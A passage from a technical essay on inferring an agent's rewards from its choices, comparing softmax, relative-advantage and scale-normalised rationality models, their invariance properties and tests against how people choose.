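Among models that use only the Q-values in the current state, only two extreme cases satisfy both IIA and affine invariance. Under IIA, the odds between two actions in such a model depend only on their own two Q-values. A positive affine transformation can turn any better-and-worse pair into any other, for example 10 and 9 into 10 and 0. Affine invariance therefore requires the odds of a better action over a worse one to be the same number k for every pair. With three actions worth 10, 9 and 0, the odds of the first over the third are k. They also equal the odds of the first over the second times the odds of the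 second over the third, or k × k. The only positive number that equals its own square is 1, so the agent chooses at random. If infinite odds are allowed, the perfect optimiser also satisfies both conditions. Any other invariant model must either let the odds between two actions depend on which other actions are available or take its scale from outside the state.

### The axioms behind softmax

Pitis gives the most complete argument for IIA in reinforcement learning. He assumes that the agent's preferences between fixed plans satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and stay consistent over time, so the preferences can be represented by Q-values. He then requires that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their Q-values, and that a better action always have a higher probability. This requirement is stronger than Luce's condition. A model that makes probabilities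 proportional to Q-values satisfies Luce's condition but not Pitis's requirement, because its odds for 10 over 9 differ from its odds for 2 over 1, even though both differences are 1.

The exponential form follows in a few lines. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one action over another when the first is better by d. With actions worth 10, 9 and 7, the odds of the first over the third must equal the product of the odds at each step:

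$$\psi(1)\,\psi(2) = \psi(3), \qquad \text{and in general} \qquad \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

If a gap of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, a gap of 2 must give 9 to 1 and a gap of 3 27 to 1. The only increasing functions that satisfy this equation for all gaps are the exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β > 0, and these give the softmax model. Relative advantages break the rule, since the same gap of 1 gave odds from 1.05 to 100 in the table above.

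The argument needs at least three actions. Pitis notes that with two actions, any monotone function of the gap satisfies IIA. A fixed error rate is one such function, so these axioms give no reason to reject relative advantages in a task where every state has two actions.

A further axiom, on the value of having a choice, requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if the action were unavailable. Together with the other axioms, it leads to the soft values of the maximum causal entropy model. Pitis calls this axiom a strong assumption that his theorem relies heavily on, but the exponential form of the choice rule does not depend on it.

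Pitis proposes the axioms as rules for designing agents, whereas Luce was trying to describe people. Showing that softmax would be a sensible way to choose does not establish that an existing agent chooses that way. The axioms also do not determine beta, so they do not supply the missing unit.

### Objections to the independence condition

The best-known objection concerns similar options. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers guesses at a person's favourite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", softmax may give each a probability of one half. Adding "feline" then gives each of the three options one third, although the new word gives no evidence about whether the person prefers dogs. A realistic model would leave "dog" at one half and split the other half between "cat" and "feline".

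Pitis accepts this objection and gives a larger example, in which a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, 10 of which are paraphrases of one another. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent and the one distinct answer 9 per cent. He recommends the nested logit model, in which the agent first chooses a group of similar actions and then an action within it, with a separate beta for each stage. If the beta within the group of paraphrases is ten times the beta between groups, the distinct answer's probability rises to 44 per cent.

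A sensible agent can also violate IIA because it is unsure what its actions are worth. Pitis illustrates this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a random guess at each action's value and takes the action with the highest guess. Suppose action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, with equal chances. The guess for a is higher in three of the four combinations, so the odds of choosing a over b are 3 to 1. If the agent can also take an action that is certainly worth 3, it chooses that action in one of the three combinations where it used to choose a, and the odds of a over b fall to 2 to 1.

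Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a broader family, random-utility models, which includes the economists' model with a random shock to each payoff. John Yellott proved in 1977, in a theorem Pitis cites, that when the shocks are independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options, IIA holds only if the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution.

These objections show that IIA is not a general law of choice, but they give little support to relative advantages. "Dog", "cat" and "feline" still get one third each if they are equally good, and the paraphrases still get 91 per cent, because a duplicate does not change the range. The model satisfies IIA where similar options make it implausible, and violates it when someone adds a terrible option that resembles neither of the others. A defender would have to argue that people judge a difference against the full range of available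 options, so that the gap between 10 and 9 seems small to them when one option is disastrous.

Pitis suggests testing any agent whose options vary by checking whether the log odds between two actions change when other actions become available or disappear. A modeller can run a similar test on the model alone by deleting an action that the agent never takes and recomputing the posterior. If the inferred goal changes, the result depends on which actions the model lists.

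### A separate scale in every state

Relative advantages were meant to ignore one multiplier, the unit of the whole reward function. They actually ignore a separate multiplier in every state. To see this, take a reward function R with advantages A(s,a), choose any positive number c(s) for each state, and define a new reward function

$$R'(s,a) = c(s)\,A(s,a)$$

1. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0, so its new reward is also 0. All other actions have a new reward of 0 or less.
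2. No policy can collect more than 0 in total, and always taking the best action collects exactly 0. The optimal value V′ is therefore 0 in every state.
3. The new Q-values are the new rewards plus the discounted value of the next state, which is 0:

$$Q'(s,a) = c(s)\,A(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V'(s')\right] = c(s)\,A(s,a)$$

4. Rescaling within the state removes c(s), because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

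$$\frac{c(s)A(s,a) - \min_b c(s)A(s,b)}{\max_b c(s)A(s,b) - \min_b c(s)A(s,b)} = \frac{A(s,a) - \min_b A(s,b)}{\max_b A(s,b) - \min_b A(s,b)}$$

The right-hand side is the relative advantage under R. Both reward functions therefore predict the same behaviour in every state, for any choice of the numbers c(s).

In *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026) prove the fact used in the second step, that the optimal value is 0 in every state exactly when the best available reward is 0 in every state. They use it to make tasks easier to solve, since an agent in such a task can find the best action from the immediate reward alone. They also prove that potential shaping can bring any reward function into this form, with the advantages as the new rewards. This corresponds to setting every c(s) to 1 in the formula above. Letting c(s) differ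 between non-tied states goes beyond shaping.

The softmax model leaves much less ambiguity about the reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that when beta is known, a softmax policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. S′-redistribution cannot occur when the reward depends only on the state and the action. The maximum causal entropy model has the same ambiguity. They also prove that an optimal policy is compatible with any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal.

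Softmax ignores only a constant added to all the action values in a state, whereas relative advantages also ignore a positive multiplier, and both numbers can differ from state to state. On the three-by-three board, a reward for each of the four actions in each of the nine squares consists of 36 numbers. If no square has all its actions tied, complete knowledge of the choice probabilities leaves the following open:

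| Rationality model | What remains undetermined | Free numbers out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, beta known | A potential for each state | 9 |
| Softmax, beta unknown | The same, plus one overall scale | 10 |
| Relative advantages | A potential and a scale for each state | 18 |

### What happens when the environment changes

Suppose an agent alternates between a desk and a stove. At the desk it can save its work or forget to, with a penalty of 1 for forgetting. At the stove it can turn off the gas or leave it on, with a penalty of 100 for leaving it on. Either way, it then moves to the other place. Each state has a relative advantage of 1 for the careful action and 0 for the careless one, so at odds of 100 to 1 the model predicts a 1 per cent error rate in both. It makes the same prediction if both penalties are 1, or if they are swapped.

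While the environment stays the same, the observer can use any of these reward functions to predict the agent or to find the best policy, which is to be careful in both places. Now suppose a new schedule leaves time for only one of the two checks in each round:

| Reward function | Cost of not saving | Cost of leaving the gas on | Predicted errors in each state | Check to keep under the new schedule |
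|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 100 | 1% | Gas |
| Equal costs | 1 | 1 | 1% | Either |
| Reversed costs | 100 | 1 | 1% | Saving |

An assistant that plans with the reversed reward function saves the work and leaves the gas on, which loses 100 per round under the true reward function instead of 1. The observer could not have detected the error from any amount of data from the old schedule, because all three reward functions fit that data equally well.

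Some harm is possible even without the new schedule if the observer has to compare imperfect policies. The true reward function ranks an agent that always turns off the gas but never saves above one that always saves but never turns off the gas, while the reversed function ranks them the other way around. Skalse and Abate prove that data from a real softmax agent lead to the correct ranking of all policies in the original environment.

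In practice, recovering the stakes with softmax is harder than the theorem implies. With beta at 1, the agent forgets to save 26.9 per cent of the time and almost never leaves the gas on. After 1,000 visits to the stove without an error, the observer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the gap is at least 5.8, but cannot tell whether it is 6 or 100. With beta at 0.05, the agent leaves the gas on 0.7 per cent of the time, which is often enough to measure. But it forgets to save 48.8 per cent of the time, and the observer needs more than 6,000 visits to the desk to distinguish this from a coin flip.

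Softmax can also give a confident wrong answer. If the agent's mistakes are slips that occur 1 per cent of the time in both places, a softmax observer infers that the two errors lose the same amount of reward. Skalse and Abate's results on misspecified models show that an observer who assumes softmax still finds the correct optimal policies in that environment if the real agent gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. They also show that the observer ranks all policies correctly only if the agent is a softmax agent, though perhaps with a different beta. With relative advantages, the ratio between the two losses stays at whatever the prior made it. This is less harmful, as long as the observer knows that the ratio came from the prior.

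Softmax also doesn't guarantee a reward function that works elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that no model invariant to potential shaping can ensure this when the discount factor changes, except in tasks where actions don't affect where the agent goes. Suppose an agent earns 1 each time it chooses to stay in room X, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, a softmax observer cannot distinguish this from a shaped reward that pays 90 for moving from X to Y, −10 for staying in Y and −100 for moving back. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, staying in X is still best under the true reward, with a value of 2. Under the shaped reward, the best plan is to move to Y and stay there, with an apparent value of 80.

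A similar result holds for changes in where actions lead, if the reward can depend on the next state. So although relative advantages lose information in the desk and stove example that softmax would have kept, an observer who plans to use the inferred reward in a new environment needs further assumptions with either model.

To check whether an application has this problem, one can multiply the advantages in a single state by 10, build the corresponding reward function and run the planner in the new environment. The fit to the old data will not change. If the recommended policy changes, it depends on the scale of the advantages in that state, which the data did not determine.

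Restricting the candidate reward functions narrows the ambiguity. Šošić and colleagues, for example, consider only rewards with a single goal. Multiplying the advantages in one state of such a task normally gives a reward function that no longer has a single goal, so the restriction excludes it. Similarly, Skalse and Abate note that potential shaping cannot turn one reward function that rewards a single transition into another such function. They add that a restriction helps only if the true reward function satisfies it.

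An agent that cares about both its work and the gas has two goals, which the method of Šošić and colleagues can represent as subgoals at the desk and the stove. But the method normalises the Q-values separately for each subgoal, so the result does not include how much one matters compared with the other.

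## Keeping absolute returns and fixing the scale

Relative advantages divide by a different number in every state, but affine invariance requires only one number for the whole task. An observer can compute all the advantages A(s,a) under a candidate reward function R, divide them by a single positive number D(R), and then apply the softmax:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\frac{A(s,a)}{D(R)}\right)$$

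Any number will do, provided that it scales with the reward and ignores offsets, so that D(xR + y) = xD(R) for every positive x and every y. One such number is the largest action gap in any state, where a state's action gap is the Q-value of its best action minus that of its worst. The proof of invariance is short:

1. In a task that never ends, replacing R with xR + y turns every advantage A into xA, because the constant cancels.
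2. Every action gap grows by the same factor x, so the largest one does too, and D becomes xD.
3. The ratio xA/xD equals A/D, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

If the task can end, the constant has to continue afterward, as with relative advantages. If D is 0, the agent is indifferent everywhere and picks at random.

In the desk and stove example, with penalties of 1 for forgetting to save and 100 for leaving the gas on, the largest gap is 100. With beta at log 100, the odds of the careful action are 100^(1/100), or about 1.05 to 1, at the desk and 100 to 1 at the stove. The agent forgets to save 48.8 per cent of the time and leaves the gas on 1 per cent of the time. Normalising in each state gave odds of 100 to 1 in both places. Doubling both penalties doesn't change these numbers. Exchanging the two penalties swaps the error rates, so the observer can now tell which mistake matters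 more.

Within one task, this model is an ordinary softmax with beta divided by D, so it avoids most of the losses from normalising in each state. A gap of one billionth no longer looks like a firm preference unless every gap in the task is that small.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same method to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Raw numerical distance is a poor measure because R and 1,000R are far apart even though they rank all policies identically. It also places a tiny reward function close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. The method first converts each reward function to a standard form, such as its advantages under some fixed policy. It then divides the result by a single norm, which measures the overall size of all the numbers together, unless that norm is 0.

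By a known theorem, two reward functions rank all policies in a task the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. These are also the only changes that leave A/D the same in every state. If the agent follows the once-per-task model, complete knowledge of its choice probabilities therefore determines the ranking of all policies.

### When one state sets the scale

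The weakness of using the largest gap is that one extreme state sets the scale for all the others. Suppose a task has 60 states like the desk, 39 like the stove, and one at the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step loses 10,000. The table gives the odds of the best action over the worst, with beta at log 100.

| State | Gap | Own gap | Largest gap in the task | 95th percentile of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
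| Desk | 1 | 100 to 1 | 1.0005 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| Stove | 100 | 100 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Cliff | 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10²⁰⁰ to 1 |

Because of the cliff, the model that uses the largest gap predicts that the agent leaves the gas on almost half the time, even if the agent never goes near the cliff. Adding a terrible action, such as steering into the barrier, can similarly make a driver seem more careless in every state, but only if the new gap is the largest in the task.

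This problem also arises in learning algorithms when designers rescale the values that a network has to predict. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) warns that forcing every value into a fixed range is sensitive to outliers, and suggests choosing the scale so that a chosen share of the values falls inside the range. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) lists the return scale for the learning algorithm DreamerV3 as the 95th percentile minus the 5th.

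A percentile of the action gaps also satisfies the condition on D, and the last column of the table shows that it keeps the cliff from affecting the stove. But the percentile depends on how the modeller counts states. For example, splitting each of the 60 desk-like states into 20 smaller ones would lower the 95th percentile from 100 to 1. The percentile can also be 0 when actions are tied in most states, even if the agent cares a great deal about the rest. DreamerV3 sets a lower limit of 1 on the return scale, which would be a mistake in an invariant rationality model because the limit is in the reward's units.

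Setting D too large is safer than setting it too small, because it has the same effect as underestimating beta. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of their true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. If the person always chooses optimally, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever beta the observer assumes. Bajgar and colleagues trained their method on simulated agents with four different values of beta, assuming each of the four in turn, and also found that slight underestimation worked better than overestimation. However, if D is far too large, the observer learns nothing.

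Using one number per task also brings back part of the bias towards nearby goals. In the long corridor, the largest gap is 1.71 if the goal is the end wall and 0.9 if it is the square beside the wall. Dividing by these numbers removes the wall's advantage, and both goals now give a gap of 0.9^(d−1) at a distance of d steps. With beta at 1, the five observed steps have a probability of 6.1 per cent if the goal is the wall and 6.5 per cent if it is the square beside the wall. But the probability is 14.1 per cent if the goal is the next square the agent would reach, because under the model an agent is still more careless when its goal is far away.

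### Fixing the worst and best outcomes

A simpler way to set the scale is by convention. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility. He uses a softmax whose sensitivity parameter plays the role of beta, and sets the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. With the scale fixed, the parameter equals the log odds of choosing a guaranteed best outcome over a guaranteed worst one.

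Applied to rewards, this method is the same as before except that D is the highest reward minus the lowest. This D is easy to compute because it doesn't require solving the task. But it depends on outcomes, even ones the agent's choices can't bring about, so an unreachable square worth 100 would make the agent seem indifferent among all the others.

Potential shaping also changes the range of rewards, but not the advantages. On the three-by-three board, the original rewards lay between 0 and 1, and the potential of 5 on the goal square gave rewards between −4 and 4.5. Under this convention, shaping therefore divides beta by 8.5. The largest action gap avoids this problem because it depends only on advantages.

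Helzner's convention gives a common unit only within a study, where all the decision problems draw on the same set of outcomes. Between studies with different outcomes, the best outcome in one may be worth far more than the best in the other, even though both count as 1. When he tests two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on insurance claims and on bets about urns, he compares sensitivities only within each task. Similarly, an observer who fixes the reward range can't assume that the beta of a driver is comparable with that of a chess player.

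Ghosal and colleagues fix the unit differently, by asking people to pursue a reward that the experimenter already knows. In their simulations, each person gives five responses to each of four calibration rewards, and the observer picks the beta that fits those responses best. Inference with this estimate was about as good as inference with the true beta. But the estimate holds only for rewards in the same units as the calibration rewards. If the calibration rewards are on a scale from 0 to 10 and the candidate rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, beta must be ten times as large for the candidates to represent the same degree of care.

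### Estimating beta together with the reward

If nobody can calibrate the agent, the observer can estimate beta and the reward from the same data, as long as something else fixes the unit. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, do this for two players with opposed interests, each of whom responds to the other by a softmax. The payoffs are weighted sums of known features. Doubling all the weights and halving beta predicts the same play, so Virk and colleagues require the weights to have a norm of 1, meaning that their squares sum to 1. Their estimator has four steps:

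1. Count how often each player takes each action.
2. Convert the frequencies to log odds against a reference action. In a softmax model, these log odds are linear in beta times the weights.
3. Find beta times the weights by least squares.
4. Take the norm of the result as beta, and divide by it to get the weights.

They prove that this identifies both quantities if and only if the players do not choose uniformly at random and the features are distinct enough for the least-squares problem to have one solution. A feature that adds the same constant to every payoff violates the second condition, because it cancels from every comparison between actions. The modeller has to leave it out, which also fixes the reward's offset.

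Their main simulation used random games with ten actions per player, five features and a true beta of 0.5, and they averaged over 50 trials. The errors in both the weights and the temperature (1/beta) shrank at close to the theoretical rate, in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 observations, they compared the method with one that takes beta as given:

| Assumed beta | Average error in the weights |
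|---|---|
| Estimated from the data | 0.124 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 0.25 | 1.045 |

The two large errors in the table are almost entirely errors of scale, although Virk and colleagues take the table as strong support for estimating beta. Assuming a beta of 1 halves all the weights, and assuming 0.25 doubles them. Because the true weight vector has length 1, these changes alone produce errors of 0.5 and 1. The ratios between the weights come from the same least-squares step in every row, so an observer who only wants to know how much the players care about one thing relative to another loses nothing by assuming the wrong beta here. The blind method also gets some help from being given the norm of the true weights, which is 1.

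In a further experiment that supports this reading, Virk and colleagues gave the true weights a norm of 5 and ran the method with assumed norms from one tenth of that value to ten times it. The estimated direction of the weights stayed accurate, while the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed norm. They also extended the method to games with several states, where it worked about as well with estimated transitions as with known ones. All the players were simulated softmax agents, so the experiments show that the estimator works when the model is true, but they did not test it on real players.

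Even if a model is identifiable in theory, a realistic amount of data may not be enough to estimate its parameters precisely. Helzner could estimate the sensitivity parameter closely from choices under uncertainty, but changes in the estimated beliefs could offset changes in the estimated utilities. Adding choices between lotteries with known probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but at his sample size it narrowed their intervals by less than 1 per cent.

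### Maximising or averaging over beta

An observer who compares a list of candidate goals has two ways to deal with an unknown beta, and they differ in whether they are invariant. Let L(β, R) be the probability of the log under an ordinary softmax model. Because the offset cancels and the scale multiplies beta,

$$L(\beta,\, xR+y) = L(x\beta,\, R)$$

If the observer gives each candidate its best-fitting β, the maximised L is exactly invariant. As β runs over all positive numbers, so does xβ, and therefore the highest value of L is the same for R and xR + y.

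In the short corridor, the agent steps left in seven trials and right in one. If it is pursuing the left goal, the best-fitting beta predicts a left step 7/8 of the time, whatever the goal is worth. If it is pursuing the right goal, the best-fitting beta is 0, which makes both directions equally likely. The likelihoods are 0.0491 and 0.0039, so the odds favour the left goal by 12.6 to 1. Valuing the left goal at 10 and the right at 1 doesn't change these odds, although it reversed the conclusion when beta was fixed at 1.

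The drawback is that each candidate goal is scored with whatever level of competence fits it best. If all the observed choices are optimal for a goal, its likelihood keeps rising with beta and approaches its limit only for a perfect agent. After the flawless walk in the long corridor, every goal to the right of the last square visited fits perfectly, which removes both the wall bias and the distance bias. But two or three steps are enough for a perfect fit, so the observer ends up assuming perfect rationality on very little evidence.

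A Bayesian would rather average over beta, with a prior p(β). For the average to be the same under R and xR for every x, the prior has to be proportional to 1/β, which gives equal weight to the range from 0.1 to 1, the range from 1 to 10 and so on. The average is then

$$\int_0^\infty L(\beta, R)\,\frac{d\beta}{\beta}$$

This integral is infinite. As β approaches 0, the agent's choices become uniformly random, so with n actions and T observed steps, L approaches (1/n)^T, which is positive. The integral of 1/β down to 0 diverges, and it still diverges when 1/β is multiplied by L. Every candidate therefore gets an infinite score, and the posterior is undefined because it is infinity divided by infinity.

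Cutting the prior off at both ends makes it proper but only approximately invariant. With beta restricted to between 0.01 and 100, the short corridor gives these odds for the left goal:

| Value of left goal | Value of right goal | Beta fixed at 1 | Averaged over beta | Maximised over beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 403 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 | 12.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | 12.6 to 1 |

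The average barely changes when the left goal's value rises tenfold. If the observer set that value to a million, even the smallest permitted beta would imply an agent that never errs, and the observer would rule out the left goal after seeing the single step to the right.

A wider prior is closer to invariant but weakens the evidence. Lowering the prior's lower limit from 0.01 to 10⁻¹⁰ cuts the odds in the first row from 8.4:1 to about 2:1, because most of the prior then describes an agent that chooses at random and whose steps provide no evidence.

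A better solution is to divide the advantages by D(R) first and then put a proper prior on beta. The prior now applies to a quantity without units, and the invariance is exact for any prior. In the short corridor, D equals the value of the goal, so both rows would give 8.4 to 1.

### Matching the utility that the agent achieves

MacDermott and colleagues avoid choosing beta by working from what the agent achieves. Their measure of goal-directedness has four steps:

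1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy could attain, from the worst possible to the best.
2. For each level, take the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
3. From this family of policies, pick the one that best predicts what the agent does.
4. Score it by how much better it predicts than uniform guessing, measured in expected log probability.

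Suppose the mouse from their earlier example, with utilities of 1 and −1, walks towards the cheese only 80 per cent of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse is a softmax with a beta of log 2, or 0.69, which also gives walking towards the cheese a probability of 80 per cent. Its expected log probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69.

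The invariance proposition holds for any change from U to aU + b where a ≠ 0. A policy with expected utility u under the first function has au + b under the second, and policies with different expected utilities under the first still differ under the second. Grouping policies by expected utility therefore gives the same groups under both functions. The most random policy in each group is the same, so the family and the score are the same too. When the mouse's utilities become 2 and −2, the best-fitting beta halves and the predicted behaviour doesn't change.

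In a Markov decision process, the family consists of the maximum causal entropy policies for all values of beta, including negative ones. Their algorithm raises beta if the agent earns more than the model policy and lowers it if the agent earns less, until the two match. The model predicts the agent best at that value of beta, so matching the achieved utility is another way of maximising over beta. In the short corridor, the difference between the two goals' scores gives the same 12.6 to 1, provided that beta cannot be negative. If beta can be negative, the right-hand goal fits equally well, because the model can then describe an agent that avoids that goal. As a remedy, MacDermott and colleagues mention giving a negative score to any agent that does worse than random.

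They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a windy grid of four rows by ten columns with a goal at the end of a cliff. For agents that took random actions at a fixed rate, the score fell from 2.4 at a rate of 10 per cent to 0.008 at 90 per cent. For optimal agents, it fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, because an easier goal gives less reason to think that reaching it was deliberate. (With four squares it rose slightly, to 18.9.)

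The observer has to be able to run other policies in the environment, so a log of the agent's actions is not enough. The score also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two agents that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment. The constant b has to be added to the total utility. Adding a constant reward at each step is equivalent only if all episodes have the same length.

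### When a normalisation stops being harmless

All these methods pick one reward function to represent many. Gao's (2026) *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* examines when economists can safely make this kind of choice. Gao groups together all the explanations that are indistinguishable while the model's assumptions stay fixed. A normalisation picks one member of each group, which is harmless only for quantities that are the same throughout the group. For example, warming from 1 to 11 degrees Celsius is an increase of 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in kelvin, so the percentage depends on where the scale puts zero. The claim that an agent values one square 50 per cent more than another likewise depends on where the reward function's zero is set.

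*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that fixing a weighted average of the rewards in each state does not affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. This normalisation can affect the comparisons if the transitions or the discount factor change.

Gao's main warning concerns what researchers add afterwards. A prior, a penalty or a bound on the parameters has to treat all members of a group alike, or it becomes a further assumption about the world. Machine learning engineers add such things all the time, usually as a penalty on the squares of the reward weights. Suppose a driver cares four times as much about safety as about speed, and the observer writes this down in different ways:

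| Normalisation | Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Penalty on the free weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed set to 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Safety set to 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The driver is the same in both rows, but the penalty is 256 times as large in the first, where it favours a driver who cares only about speed. In the second row, it favours a driver who cares only about safety.

Leaving the scale free is no better. With beta fixed at 1, the penalty shrinks all the weights together, which is equivalent to assuming a less reliable driver. If the observer also estimates beta, dividing the weights by 10 and multiplying beta by 10 gives the same fit with a hundredth of the penalty. The optimiser then keeps shrinking the weights towards 0 and increasing beta without limit, so it never reaches a solution.

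Gao prefers to fix the norm of the whole vector, as Virk and colleagues do, because setting one weight to 1 distorts distances when that weight's true value is close to 0. The weights (1, 100) and (1, 200) are 100 apart, but their directions differ by less than a third of a degree. With a norm of 1, the penalty on squared weights is the same for every candidate and drops out. The units of the features still matter. Measuring distance in kilometres instead of metres makes its weight 1,000 times as large before normalisation, so a uniform prior over directions means something different in each case. For the once-per-task model, a prior on A/D avoids this problem, since the scaled advantages do not depend on the units of the features or on the reward's scale or offset.

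He also proves that no patch can remove a true singularity while keeping the original quantity, its invariance and its continuity. This applies to the common programming habit of adding a small number to a denominator to prevent division by zero. If the observer divides by D + 0.01 instead of D, a task whose largest gap is 100 gives odds of almost exactly 100 to 1 in the state with that gap. Dividing all rewards by 10,000 reduces the gap to 0.01 and the odds to 10 to 1. Treating D = 0 as a separate case keeps the invariance but leaves the jump at zero.

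### What each method keeps and loses

| Method | Affine invariance | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest gap in the task | Exact | Ratios between gaps in different states; a fixed meaning for beta | One extreme state or action can make the agent seem careless everywhere |
| Divide by a percentile of the gaps | Exact | The same ratios, with less influence from outliers | The result depends on how one counts states, and fails if the percentile is 0 |
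| Set worst and best outcomes to 0 and 1 | Exact | The same ratios, without solving the task first | Beta is comparable only where the outcomes are the same; potential shaping changes the scale |
| Estimate beta and weights with a norm of 1 | Exact | Relative weights and an estimate of reliability | The estimate of beta depends on the assumed norm and the units of the features |
| Maximise over beta for each candidate | Exact | Ratios between gaps | Short flawless logs imply a perfect agent |
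| Average over beta in the reward's own units | Approximate | Uncertainty about reliability | Large changes of scale can still reverse the conclusion |
| Divide by D(R), then average over beta | Exact | Ratios between gaps and uncertainty about reliability | The weaknesses of the chosen D |
| Match the achieved utility | Exact, even for negative multipliers | Ratios between gaps | Needs access to the environment and a separate rule against perverse agents |

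## Checking the model against how people choose

Absolute-return models predict that people make fewer mistakes as the gap between two actions grows in absolute terms, whereas affine-invariant models predict this only when the gap grows relative to the other available options. One can test these predictions by measuring how people's mistakes change as the stakes rise.

Changing the reward's units cannot show whether people respond to higher stakes. If a modeller rewrites an experiment's payoffs in cents instead of euros and forgets to divide beta by 100, a softmax model predicts far fewer mistakes, but the participants see the same coins and choose as before. Paying the participants 100 times as much does raise the stakes, and people may or may not respond. An affine-invariant model predicts the same choices after either change. An absolute-return model whose beta has a unit, such as 1 per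 euro, can handle the conversion to cents correctly and still predict fewer mistakes when the pay rises.

The models make different predictions about three real changes:

| Change | Absolute returns | One scale per task | Relative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all payoffs in the task by 10 | Fewer mistakes | No change | No change |
| Make the gap in one state ten times as large as elsewhere | Fewer mistakes there than elsewhere | Fewer mistakes there than elsewhere | No change |
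| Add a terrible action to one state | Same odds between the other actions | Same odds, unless the new gap is the largest in the task | Odds between the other actions move towards even |

### Contextual utility

Economists have studied noisy choice mostly with lotteries. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, proposes a model called contextual utility, in which the probability of choosing lottery S over lottery T is

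$$P(S) = H\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{V(S)-V(T)}{u(z_{\max})-u(z_{\min})}\right)$$

V is a lottery's expected utility, and z_max and z_min are the best and worst outcomes that either lottery could produce. λ corresponds to beta. H is an increasing function that equals one half when the lotteries have equal expected utility. If H is the logistic function, this is a softmax over two options with beta divided by the range of outcome utilities. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the choice probabilities, so the model is affine invariant. Wilcox took the idea partly from experiments on hearing, in which people confuse two tones more often when the experiment includes a wider range of tones.

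His main reason for dividing by the range concerns risk aversion. Suppose Anne and Bob can each take £100 for certain or a lottery with equal chances of £50 and £150. The lottery has the same average payoff but is riskier, so the more risk-averse person should be more likely to take the certain £100. Bob's utility is the square root of the amount and Anne's is its natural logarithm, so Anne is more risk-averse.

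| | Bob | Anne | Anne, utilities multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the certain £100 | 10 | 4.605 | 46.05 |
| Expected utility of the lottery | 9.659 | 4.461 | 44.61 |
| Difference | 0.341 | 0.144 | 1.438 |
| Chance of taking the £100, softmax with beta = 1 | 58.4% | 53.6% | 80.8% |
| Difference divided by the range of utilities | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Chance of taking the £100, contextual utility with λ = 10 | 65.9% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

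The softmax model makes Anne look less cautious than Bob. Multiplying Anne's utilities by 10 reverses this, although it doesn't change which lotteries Anne prefers. This can happen because greater risk aversion implies larger ratios of utility differences, but not larger differences. The result about ratios is a theorem that John Pratt published in 1964. For any three amounts of money, the utility gain from the lowest to the middle amount is a larger share of the gain from the lowest to the highest for Anne than for Bob. Contextual utility makes the choice depend on this share, so for lotteries over three amounts it always ranks people with the same λ correctly by risk aversion.

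### One scale per person

Fixing the scale once for each person would not have solved the problem. Wilcox tried setting the range of each person's utilities over all the prizes in an experiment to 1, which is the lottery version of normalising once per task. This ranked people correctly for a pair of lotteries over £0, £50 and £100, but not for a similar pair over £50, £100 and £150. A very risk-averse person's utility rises steeply from £0 to £50 and is almost flat above that, so the differences in utility between the higher prizes are a tiny fraction of the overall range and the model predicts near-random choices.

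He also considered letting λ vary between people. He estimated λ and risk aversion separately for each of 53 people, using data on 500 choices per person. The more risk-averse people had higher values of λ, by just enough to rank everyone correctly for the prizes in that experiment. But the same relationship would give the wrong ranking for prizes of £100, £150 and £200.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that Wilcox's requirement is too strong. Suppose we add a small risk to a lottery's best outcome without changing the average. An extremely risk-averse person judges both lotteries almost entirely by their worst outcome, which is the same in both, and is therefore nearly indifferent between them. A moderately risk-averse person prefers the original lottery more strongly. If choices reflect the strength of preferences, the extremely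 risk-averse person should choose the original less reliably than the moderately risk-averse person does.

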